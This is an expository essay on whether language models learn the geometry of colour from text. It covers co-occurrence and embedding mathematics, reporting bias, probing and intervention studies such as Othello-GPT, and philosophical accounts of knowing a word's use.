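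Going round the ring from red, the slowest cosine wave has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying red's row by these values and adding up gives

1 + 0.25 − 0.05 + 0 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.4

which is 1.4 times red's own value. Orange's row gives 0.7, which is 1.4 times orange's value of 0.5, and the other rows work in the same way. The eigenvalue of this wave is therefore 1.4, and so is that of the matching sine wave. The full set of eigenvalues is 2.2, 1.4 (twice), 0.4 (twice) and 0.2.

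The pattern with eigenvalue 2.2 gives all six words the same number, so it doesn't distinguish one colour from another. It reflects the tendency of colour words to occur together. Researchers remove it by subtracting the average position of the six words from each word, which is called centring. The remaining eigenvalues add up to 3.8, and the pair with eigenvalues of 1.4 each contributes 2.8 of this, or 74% of the remaining variance. Plotted along that pair of patterns, the words form a regular hexagon with a radius of √(2 × 1.4 / 6) = 0.68.

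A plot of the hexagon makes the ring look tidier than it is. In the plane, red is 0.68 from orange, 1.18 from yellow and 1.37 from green. If we include the other dimensions, the distances are 1.00, 1.34 and 1.41. In the full embeddings, neighbouring colours are clearly closer together than other pairs, but green is only slightly further from red than yellow is.

Nothing in the calculation refers to colour, so six nonsense syllables with the same counts would form the same hexagon. We could also rotate or flip the hexagon without changing any distances, which matters for whether relations among words can fix a meaning.

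The symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the colours will be in the right order. Writers often mention contrasting colours together, as with red and green traffic lights. Suppose that opposites had a co-occurrence of 0.5 and all other pairs of different colours had 0.1. Co-occurrence would still depend only on distance around the ring, but the largest eigenvalue after centring would now be 1.3, for the pair of waves that go round twice. This pair would carry 63% of the variance and place the six words on a triangle, with red and green together at one corner, orange and blue at another, and yellow and purple at the third. For text to produce a hue circle in this way, colour words must occur together more often when their hues are closer.

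### The months with their shared sentences removed

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on English Wikipedia. They kept the 25,000 most common words, which left about 2.7 billion words of text, and counted pairs up to 16 words apart, giving more weight to closer pairs. Much as the theory assumes, two months co-occurred less often the longer the interval between them, and the decline was similar for every starting month. The months' embeddings formed a loop in calendar order, and so did their hidden states in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

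They then took out the direct evidence about how the months relate to each other. The paper describes this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but the researchers actually edited the table and left the text alone. They set all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for chance, and kept the entries for every other pair of words. If the embeddings had been as long as the vocabulary, they would have reproduced these zeros, and the circle would have disappeared. The researchers used embeddings of 1,000 numbers instead. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their embeddings closely matched the original co-occurrences that the edit had erased. (They left "May" out when choosing the directions to plot, because the word is also a verb.)

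The circle survives because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns in the table grow with the number of seasonal words, so they are large. The edit changes only 144 entries and hardly disturbs those patterns. A compressed embedding keeps them and places each month according to all the words it occurs with. The months end up in order because they occur with similar words, as Harris's hypothesis suggests, even when the table doesn't record how often they occur with each other.

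Two smaller tests support this explanation. In the first, the table contained only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month pairs still set to zero, and the embeddings again put the months in order. In the second, the words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, and the order was lost, because numbers have no season and so carry no information about where a month belongs.

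### What could do this for hue

For colours, the helpers would be words that appear with some hues more than others. "Ember" and "rust" suggest red and orange, "moss" suggests green, and "lavender" suggests purple. Words for things that change colour may be especially useful, because these things often pass through neighbouring hues, so text about them would link colours that are close together on the ring. Many tomatoes ripen from green through yellow and orange to red, and a sunset can go from yellow through orange and red to purple.

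There is evidence that text carries such associations. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan looked for links between colours and adjectives in word embeddings, such as red with hot and blue with cold. *Learning about color from language* (2025), by the same researchers, confirmed that these links are part of the statistical structure of language. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* finds that, across a broad range of concepts, GPT-4's ratings of how strongly each concept goes with a colour correlate strongly with people's. But GPT-4 wasn't trained only on text, so this is weaker evidence about text alone.

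The contrast between hot and cold couldn't produce a circle by itself. If orange is the hottest colour and blue the coldest, the six colours fall on a line, with red and yellow at one point and purple and green at another. Separating the colours in each pair takes at least one more contrast, independent of temperature. Seasonal words can arrange the months in a circle because they cover the whole year. The words that arrange the colours would similarly have to cover the whole range of hues.

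Karkada and colleagues mention colour as a likely case for their theory but didn't measure it. A direct test would count how often colour words occur together and check whether the counts fall with distance in hue. It would then erase those counts and see whether the circle remains.

Results from outside text are mixed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) counted how often colours occur together in a collection of small photographs. The layout of colours derived from these counts resembled the one in human colour vision, and the layouts from text-trained models were similar. Colours in the visible world therefore seem to have roughly the statistics needed to produce this layout. The paper attributes the similarity to text and images recording the same world, which makes their co-occurrence patterns converge. Its mathematical argument applies strictly only if each medium preserves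 all the information about what happened, and written descriptions don't.

There is also reason to think that some hues may be special. *Harmonious Color Pairings* (2025) found that how much people like a pair of hues depends on which hues they are, not just on the angle between them. This result is about taste, but if taste affects which colours people wear, paint and write about together, the counts for colour words won't be perfectly symmetrical either.

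### Loops in larger models

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked for such loops in larger models and did include colour. They took colour names from an online survey by the webcomic xkcd and put each one into a sentence about the colour of an object. An OpenAI embedding model turned each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers. When the researchers reduced these lists to the three directions in which they varied most, the colours lay roughly around a loop, in the order of the colour wheel.

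The researchers had first removed dull colours, very bright ones, names that don't obviously refer to a colour and some outliers, so the loop is made up of vivid colours with plain names, and we can learn little from it about grey or beige. They also examined only the finished model, so they did not show that co-occurrence produced the loop.

Getting the hues in the right order is also a weaker result than getting the distances between them right. Modell and colleagues compared the distance between two points along each loop with the distance between the things they stand for. For dates of the year, the correlation was 0.97. For colours, they judged a match with distance around the hue circle only "weakly plausible". A model can also space things consistently on a scale other than the obvious one. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but recent years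 were further apart. The correlation reached 0.99 when the researchers used a logarithmic scale that counted back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) measured hues more finely, in a model that processes images as well as text. It used 100 hues equally spaced around HSV, a colour wheel common in software. In the model, they formed a closed but warped loop, with the hues that English speakers call "green" bunched together. The paper attributes the warping to the categories of language, but part of it could come from the HSV wheel, which has a long stretch of green where people see little change. For text-only models, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) found only a weak match with human colour vision.

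### What the proof leaves out

The theorem is about simple embeddings, whereas current language models are transformers, a different kind of program. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, argue that next-token prediction also leads a model to break a table down into its main patterns, in this case a table of which words follow which contexts, and that the model learns the most important patterns first. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) reaches a related result, that contexts followed by the same set of tokens come to share part of their representation, and supports it with experiments on artificial data and small samples of real text. These results make it plausible that large models learn in a similar way. But the rows of these tables are whole contexts instead of single words, so the theorem about the circle doesn't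 directly carry over.

A transformer can also use context to change the geometry of its representations. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word "May" alone, its hidden state did not fit the pattern of the other months in any layer. When they wrote "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers. Colour words are also ambiguous: "orange" is a fruit, "green" is a political movement and "blue" can mean sad. A simple embedding averages over these uses, but a transformer can separate them. Its colour circle may therefore be clearer than the theorem predicts when the context is about colour, and absent when it isn't.

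Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found a similar dependence on context with stars. In most of the seven large models they tested, the hidden states for stars and constellations lay on a sphere that matched their positions in the sky, with typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees in the better cases. The sphere was prominent when the prompt asked what was near a star, but weak when the prompt was about something else, such as the origin of the star's name. The models could also state the coordinates of stars much more accurately than the sphere would allow, so it isn't clear what they use the sphere for. The paper leaves open how well co-occurrence explains it.

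At least one curve of this kind affects a model's answers. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), Modell found a curve in Llama 2-7b for the release dates of songs, films and books. Moving the hidden states along the curve could make the model give a later or earlier year, as intended. A colour loop would need a similar test before we could say a model uses it.

Real colour words also fit the ring less neatly than the six in the example. English has eleven basic colour terms, but black, white and grey have no hue, pink is usually a pale red, and brown is mostly a dark orange. The remaining six may not be equally spaced. With unequal spacing, the formula for the loop no longer holds, but the general picture probably does. Karkada and colleagues tried the names of American states, which are spread unevenly over a map. They had to compute the patterns numerically,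 but the largest ones still varied smoothly across the country. Distortions also arise when a corpus covers some topics more than others. In their embeddings of years, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at length. Colour words therefore probably form a lopsided loop with the hues in the right order.

### Colours that go without saying

A more serious worry is that people tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. Most bananas in shops are yellow, so a writer who mentions a banana has little reason to give its colour unless it is green. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. This tendency to leave out the obvious is called reporting bias.

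To measure its effects, they asked online workers how often 521 everyday objects have each of the eleven basic colours, and compared the answers with the books. Objects that could be any colour, such as shirts, had a colour word in front of them about 20% of the time, compared with under 6% for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. When the books did mention a colour for these single-colour objects, the most frequent colour was the typical one in only 44% of cases. Language models of the time did no better, with GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT picking the typical colour for between 34% and 43% of the single-colour objects. The researchers concluded that the bias limits what a model can learn from text alone.

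That conclusion was premature. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with larger text-only models. After seeing five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 was right for 82% of the single-colour objects and the largest version of PaLM, a Google model, for 81%, compared with 20% for the smallest GPT-3. As the PaLM models grew, their answers agreed more with people's judgments and slightly less with the counts from books, so the larger models were evidently not just repeating the colour word that most often comes before "banana".

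It is less clear how the models did this. The counts cover only colour words directly before the object's name, so the models may have learned the typical colours from longer passages. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the word "most" in their question could have helped, if writers rarely use it with unusual colours. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models trained on images and captions, points out that colours are relatively easy. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can combine what it has learned about "black" with an object it has rarely seen described that way. The paper finds that reporting bias interferes more with learning concepts that don't combine so regularly, such as what happens before an event.

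Reporting bias probably does less harm to the colour circle than to a model's knowledge of what colour bananas are. The circle depends on which colours appear in similar contexts, and texts that describe bananas as green too often still link green with yellow, its neighbour on the circle. The harm would come from unusual colours on the far side of the circle from an object's usual one, such as blue lobsters, which link blue with an animal mostly described as red. A model could therefore have the hues in the right order and still get the colour of bananas wrong. As Liu and colleagues note about their own test, a model could also match every object with its typical colour without having any information about where that colour lies among the others.

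## Colour inside language models: representations and how they are tested

A loop of colour words in a model's hidden states could be a by-product of training that doesn't affect the model's output. Similarly, a thermometer on the wall carries information about a room's temperature, but the heating doesn't depend on it. A thermostat's sensor does control the heating, and it will give the wrong temperature for the room if it is mounted above a radiator. When philosophers say that a system represents something, they usually mean that it has a state like the sensor's, which affects what the system does and can be wrong.

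### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into three conditions that researchers can test in a language model: information, use and the possibility of error. In the red cup example, the model's hidden state just before it writes the cup's colour again should differ reliably between stories with red cups and stories with blue ones. If we change the part of the state that carries this difference, the model should write another colour.

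The condition about error is harder to test. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the response is about whatever causes it, it is about flies-or-bees and is never mistaken. Most theories avoid this by appealing to function. The response is about flies because evolution selected it for catching them. In a language model, training can fill the role of evolution. Once we know what a state is supposed to track, we can examine particular mistakes. If the model writes that the red cup is blue, a probe may read "blue" from its hidden state, and shifting the state towards "red" may correct the answer. The mistake would then come from a state that misrepresented the cup's colour. In the experiments on lists of pairs, by contrast, the model sometimes answered wrongly when its state contained the right pairing, so those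 mistakes were failures to use the information.

Not everyone accepts this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation by itself explains a system's success or failure. It also objects that Harding makes the notion of representation less general by tying it to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for identifying beliefs. The dispute currently matters little for colour because hardly anyone has tested whether text-only models use the information.

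A claim that a model represents the colour circle requires further evidence, because it concerns relations among colours. The distances between the model's states for "red", "orange" and "green" would have to mirror the distances between the colours, and the model's success at some task would have to depend on this match. Millière and Buckner require this dependence because one can find matching structures almost anywhere.

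### Probes, controls and interventions

A probe tests whether a state carries information. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies the hidden state x by a table W of learned numbers, which gives a score for each possible answer, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(Wx)

Researchers train the probe on states whose answers they know and test it on others. To predict a quantity such as lightness, they leave out the softmax and fit the numbers directly.

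*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warns that it isn't obvious what we can infer from a good score. A hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a probe with that much input may learn a task by itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. Someone who trains a probe to tell warm colours from cool ones could also toss a coin for each colour word and train a second probe of the same kind to predict the results. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first is probably memorising words. The difference between their scores is called selectivity. Another check is to run the probe on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing.

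To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene on the hidden state. The simplest intervention adds a direction v:

new x = x + αv

Here v might be the average state for blue things minus the average state for red things, and α sets the size of the shift. If the model uses this colour information, its answer should change from "red" to "blue" and otherwise remain sensible.

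Language models can contain information that they do not use. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, the tendency of a verb to favour one sentence structure over another. They extracted lists of numbers from language models and edited the part that carried the bias, which shifted the models' choice of structure as predicted. The lists also carried information about prediction errors, but the models did not use it when they produced sentences.

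### A board that nobody showed the model

The best-known demonstration that a model uses its internal representations comes from the game of Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games of Othello. It received each game as a list of squares, such as E3 or C5, without any rules or pictures of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. The researchers also trained a version using only games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of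 the time, so memorising whole games can't explain its success.

Finding a legal move normally requires knowing the colour of the discs already on the board. The list of moves doesn't state these colours, and they change as the game goes on. The researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's hidden states. A two-layer probe had an error rate of only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. Linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20%.

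Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had scored poorly because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Probes trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white, reached an accuracy of 99.6%. A poor score can therefore mean that a model organises the information differently from the researchers. The same may be true when a model's colours don't match a colour space designed around human vision.

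They then changed the model's internal representation of the board. In each of 1,000 test positions, they pushed the hidden states in the direction for "mine" or "yours" at one square, and compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

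The forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* objects that, in most positions, the list of legal moves reveals much of the board. A probe can therefore partly reconstruct the board from the states of any model that can work out the legal moves, and the interventions might only be changing the list of moves.

Nanda and colleagues have evidence against this for the first half of the game. They compared the earliest layer from which they could read the whole board correctly with the earliest from which they could read all the legal moves. The moves started to be readable at an earlier layer than the board only from about move 30, and this became more common as the game went on. The model may therefore use a shortcut in the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. However, interventions on the board still worked in endgames, with an average of 0.11 errors.

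Later work is mixed on how general the result is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on the game learned very similar features of the board. But *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that, for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games treated the two openings differently. This version also failed as soon as the researchers diverted games from the moves it predicted, whereas the version trained on random games still performed almost perfectly. Millière and Buckner cite this and other work as evidence that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than on one consistent method.

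In other board-game models, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak link between the board a probe reads from a model's hidden state and the move the model predicts. The changes to the hidden state that would most alter the probe's reading were almost at right angles to those that would most alter the predicted move. Training a model to make the board easier for a probe to read hardly improved its moves. Good probe results therefore don't show whether a particular model uses what the probe finds.

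### Eighteen colour words

For colour, perceptual colour space can take the place of the Othello board. The usual choice is CIELAB, which locates each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared this space with the hidden states of three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. All three are small by current standards. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in missing words, and ELECTRA to spot substituted ones, rather than to predict the next token.

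The colours came from a survey that collected 51 names for each of 330 colour chips from speakers of American English. The researchers used the 18 most common names, including "red", "turquoise" and "maroon", and averaged the coordinates of the chips that people gave each name. They then ranked the similarities between colours in CIELAB and in the models, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. One comparison might be whether red is closer to orange or to green.

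The highest value was 0.33, for one layer of RoBERTa, which means the rankings agreed on about two thirds of comparisons. Unrelated rankings would agree on half. The model was given a colour word with no sentence around it, and the average across layers in that condition was close to zero. In simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", the models averaged between 0.14 and 0.19, and the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached 0.24 and 0.23. The simple embedding model fastText, which ignores context, also scored 0.23, and plain co-occurrence statistics scored between 0.11 and 0.17. BERT's score rose with model size, from 0.08 to 0.24.

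The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of the chips. The input for each chip was an average of the model's states for the names people had given that chip, weighted by how many people chose each name. In the control task, they shuffled the chips' coordinates. With the control score subtracted, the probes explained 74% to 78% of the variance using the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, and 70% to 72% using plain co-occurrence statistics.

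The probe's input already contains information about human colour perception, which could account for these high scores. If 30 people call a chip red and 21 call it orange, the probe receives a 30-to-21 mixture of the two words. It could assign each word a point in colour space and place the chip between the two points in that proportion. This should work even if the model's states for "red" and "orange" were arbitrary lists of numbers. Shuffling the coordinates wouldn't expose the problem, because it also breaks the link between the mixtures and the colours. This problem would also explain why co-occurrence statistics did nearly as well as the language models. The comparison of rankings doesn't have this flaw, so its lower scores are better evidence about how the models arrange colours.

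Abdou and colleagues also asked which words matched perception best. Words in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death" tended to match less well, while words that often directly describe nouns matched better. This fits the idea that uses like "in the red", which have little to do with how anything looks, make a word's position among the colours less precise. Warm colours, including red, matched better than cool ones.

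### From "bright red" to "mysterious skyscape"

In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) used nearly a million colour names, such as "mysterious skyscape", from a website where people invent them. They measured how well the states of three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, matched the colours. The match was generally poor, and it got worse as the names became more subjective.

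The same models did much better when they had to compare two colours. After some worked examples, they had to fill the gap in sentences such as "rotten meat red is ... than ripe red pepper" with one of 81 comparatives, in this case "darker". The average score for a sample of yellows was 0.68, where a model scores 1 for always ranking the right word first and 0.5 for always ranking it second. A model could raise its score by favouring common words like "darker" and "lighter". Even so, the scores held up for highly subjective names, where the match with colour space was worst.

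In October 2026, Loyola and colleagues examined newer models that do predict the next token. They gave each model short colour descriptions and averaged its hidden states over the tokens in each description. They calculated the similarity between every pair of descriptions and compared these similarities with those between the colours in CIELAB. They measured the match with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 for a perfect match up to scale and close to 0 for unrelated patterns. Its value also depends on the number of examples, so they repeated the test with five random samples of 122 English descriptions.

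The table gives the averages for these samples. The last two columns come from a separate analysis, which split the English descriptions by whether they contained one of the eleven basic colour terms, such as "red" or "green". Layer 0 is the embeddings.

| Model | Best match | Layer of best match | Match at last layer | Best match with a basic term | Best match without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
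| Gemma 2 2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | about 4, but variable | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The best match was in the embeddings for three of the five models, although the paper's abstract places it in "intermediate layers". The match in the embeddings must come from the individual tokens, as we would expect if co-occurrence gives colour words a rough order before the later layers process them.

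Shared tokens could also explain part of the match. "Dark green" and "light green" are fairly similar colours, but they also contain the same token, so averaging over tokens will make their states similar in almost any model. This would improve the overall match even if the embedding of "green" were no closer to that of "blue" than to that of "red". It could also help to explain why descriptions with a basic colour term matched about four times as well as those without one. Testing single colour words, as Abdou and colleagues did, could separate the two explanations.

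Loyola and colleagues also compared how the models arranged the same colours when they were described in different languages. In the embeddings of the text-only models, the average match between languages was between 0.60 and 0.71, much higher than the match with perception. By the last layer, it had fallen to between 0.29 and 0.56. They conclude that the models learn a geometry of how people talk about colour, which languages partly share, rather than of how colours look.

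A probe could nevertheless distinguish warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy in layer 6 of Mistral, 95.0% in layer 4 of Llama and 90.8% in layer 2 of Qwen. But a probe could get many descriptions right just by learning whether "red", "orange", "blue" and "green" are warm or cool, so these results provide little evidence about how the models represent distances between hues.

Loyola and colleagues also claim that layers that match colour space more closely are better for colour tasks. Their main example is a correlation of 0.70 in Llama between the match at each layer and a probe's accuracy on warm and cool. However, they calculated 120 such correlations, and only 15 (12.5%) were statistically significant, when about six would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.38. The layer that best matches colour space also isn't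 always the one where a probe is most accurate. Mistral's probe was most accurate in layer 6, but in the matched samples the model's states fitted colour space best in the embeddings. And since the probes were separate programs trained by the researchers, their accuracy doesn't show what the models themselves use. The researchers leave interventions to future work.

### What models answer about colour

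Models seem to do much better when researchers ask them about colours directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models to rate the similarity of 14 colours, two at a time, from 0 to 1. The prompt gave the colours as web colour codes and included three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's. When the researchers arranged a larger set of colours so that those GPT-4 rated as similar were close together, the colours formed a colour wheel.

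GPT-4 learned from images as well as text. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, had lower correlations with people's ratings, but both were above 0.6. The researchers doubt that images explain GPT-4's advantage, because it improved about as much on musical pitch and taste as on colour. The human colour ratings came from a classic published study, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But recall can't explain all the results, because GPT-4's correlation for pitch was 0.92, and the researchers had only just collected those human ratings.

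The colour codes raise another problem. The code #FF0000 stands for 255 units of red light and no green or blue, and #A020F0, a purple, stands for 160 units of red, 32 of green and 240 of blue. A model that can read these codes can estimate how different two colours are by comparing the numbers, without any internal arrangement of the words "red" and "purple". This is a legitimate way to answer, but it makes the test less informative about how the model represents the words.

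A second experiment did require colour words. The models and a group of people named 330 colours, choosing from the same 15 names. The people saw the colours, while the models again received codes. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most common answer for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for the people. On a scale where 1 means that two groups divide the colours identically, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers. Results from different experiments with people scored between 0.73 and 0.75 against each other.

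GPT-4 also followed some differences between languages. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue, "siniy", and light blue, "goluboy". When asked in Russian, GPT-4 most often chose "siniy" for 18 of the colours and "goluboy" for 33. The Russian speakers' totals were 29 and 26. GPT-4 therefore distinguished the two blues but put the boundary in a somewhat different place from Russian speakers.

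*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (June 2026) asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly people associate 71 colours with different concepts. Its ratings predicted people's ratings better than earlier methods that estimated the associations from images. The paper also used GPT-4's ratings to choose colours for charts, and people could work out what the colours stood for. Some of these palettes worked better than ones based on human ratings. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results probably understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

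### How weak geometry and good answers can coexist

The low matches in hidden states and the high correlations in ratings come from different models, and GPT-4 is much more capable than those in the table. The difference between models can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 study by Loyola and colleagues found both a poor match with colour space and good comparisons in the same models.

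A measure of overall similarity between hidden states can miss an orderly arrangement of colours that the model could use, because the states also carry information about grammar, spelling, topic and much else. Suppose the squared distance between two states is the sum of a part for colour and a part for everything else. The colour part might be 1 between "red" and "orange" and 4 between "red" and "green". If everything else adds 9 for "orange", partly because it is also a fruit, and only 3 for "green", the totals are 10 and 7. "Red" is then closer to "green" overall, but "orange" is still closer in the colour part, which a later layer could read separately.

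The low match at the last layer is less surprising given that the model uses that layer's states to predict the next token. The next word after "dark green" might be "paint", "leaves" or "and", and the options after "dark red" might be much the same. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the later layers replace perceptual detail with whatever helps with prediction.

The prompt probably matters too. Their models read only the descriptions, with no question about similarity. A model may arrange colours by hue only when the task requires it, as happened with star positions in the star study.

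A model could also answer well without any colour geometry. English text contains many statements that orange is a mixture of red and yellow, or that crimson is a deep red. A model that had learned these as separate facts could give sensible ratings for many pairs of colours. Good answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has a colour circle, just as a low overall match is weak evidence that it lacks one. To find out, researchers would have to change how the colours are arranged inside a model and see whether its answers change.

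### Changing the colour inside a model

Work on days and months provides a good precedent for such an experiment. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They grouped its hidden states by the correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the average state for each day. The days formed a loop in the right order. The model's probabilities formed a matching loop, because the model assigned most of the probability to the right day and most of the rest to the days on either side.

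They then moved the hidden state from one day to another in small steps. When they moved it along the loop from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved it in a straight line through the middle of the loop, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. The shape of the loop therefore affects the answers.

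In the same study, the researchers compared distances between hidden states for the months of the year with distances between the model's answers. The correlation was 0.89 when they measured along the loop, but only 0.53 when they measured in straight lines. Loyola and colleagues used a measure that ignores any such loop, so they could have missed some of the order among the colours.

Researchers have intervened on colour words in text models, but in a task that doesn't depend on how colours are related. A typical prompt says that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and asks for the colour of the pencil. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used path patching to trace how GPT-2 Medium finds the answer. This method replaces the signal from one part of the model to another and records the effect. Some attention heads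 copy a colour word from the list. Others, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes in a larger GPT-2 model, carry information about which object the question is about. Like the binding experiments, this shows that the model uses the colour word in its context, but not that it uses how blue relates to other colours.

Researchers have intervened on colour itself in models that process images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* used 60 photographs of objects in six colours. The researchers removed the direction for an object's actual colour from the model's states, added the direction for another colour, and asked the model what colour the object was. With their most reliable method, the three models named the new colour at least 84.7% of the time. The directions came from artificial images with a single shade for each colour,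 but they also worked on photographs with shadows and varied shades.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) had less success with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The study used pictures of colour words in coloured ink, such as "RED" written in blue. Steering the written word worked for every pair of colours, but steering the ink colour had only a weak effect. In both studies, the states came from pictures, so we can't infer from the results what a model can learn about hue from text.

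No one appears to have done a comparable intervention on hue in a text-only model. The evidence that such models represent the arrangement of colours is therefore correlational. Their states carry some information about it, but we don't know whether the models use it. Wurgaft and colleagues have shown how to move a state along a loop, and Zhou and colleagues have shown how to edit a property that comes in degrees, so the tools for a direct test exist. One could ask a model for the colour of a ripe tomato and move the model's hidden state along the hue loop from red towards green. If the model uses the loop, its answer should pass through orange and yellow, and its judgments of which colours are similar to the tomato's should shift with it.

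## Using a word and saying how it is used

Asking a model about "red" is easier, but the answer may not show how the model uses the word. Any current chatbot will describe the colour and explain the idioms, probably better than most people could. But a corpus contains plenty of dictionaries and usage guides, so the model may be repeating their explanations while using the word through a quite different process.

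### Three senses of "explicit"

Whether a model's knowledge of "red" is explicit depends on what we mean by "explicit". It could mean that the model can state how people use the word. It could mean that researchers can identify the knowledge in the model's internal state, using probes and interventions. Or it could mean that the stated account guides the model's use of the word, so that it writes "in the red" about a theatre because it has the rule that the phrase means debt, and would write something else if it had a different rule.

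A model could have any of these without the others. Most fluent speakers use "red" correctly all their lives but can define it only by listing red things. If you ask them why a fox has red fur but not scarlet fur, they will say that "scarlet" sounds wrong. A dictionary defines "red" well, and you can point to the entry, but it doesn't classify a rusty gate as red or not red.

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, was explicit in all three senses. It reached its conclusions by applying written rules, and when a doctor asked for a reason, it displayed the rule it had applied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts such systems with language models, whose calculations are highly nonlinear and provide no rule to display. When a language model explains its choice of a word, it writes new text the same way it writes everything else, so the explanation may be true but isn't guaranteed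 to be.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. People can consider rules well or badly, since they can pick an irrelevant rule or misjudge when it applies. If considering a rule well required first considering a second rule, considering the second well would require a third, and so on, and nobody would ever act. So people must sometimes act intelligently without considering a rule first.

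Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a related conclusion in sections 185 to 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to write a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he continued in the same way. Everything up to 1000 fits the pupil's understanding of the rule as well as the teacher's. The teacher can explain the rule further, but the pupil can also interpret the words of the explanation in an unexpected way.

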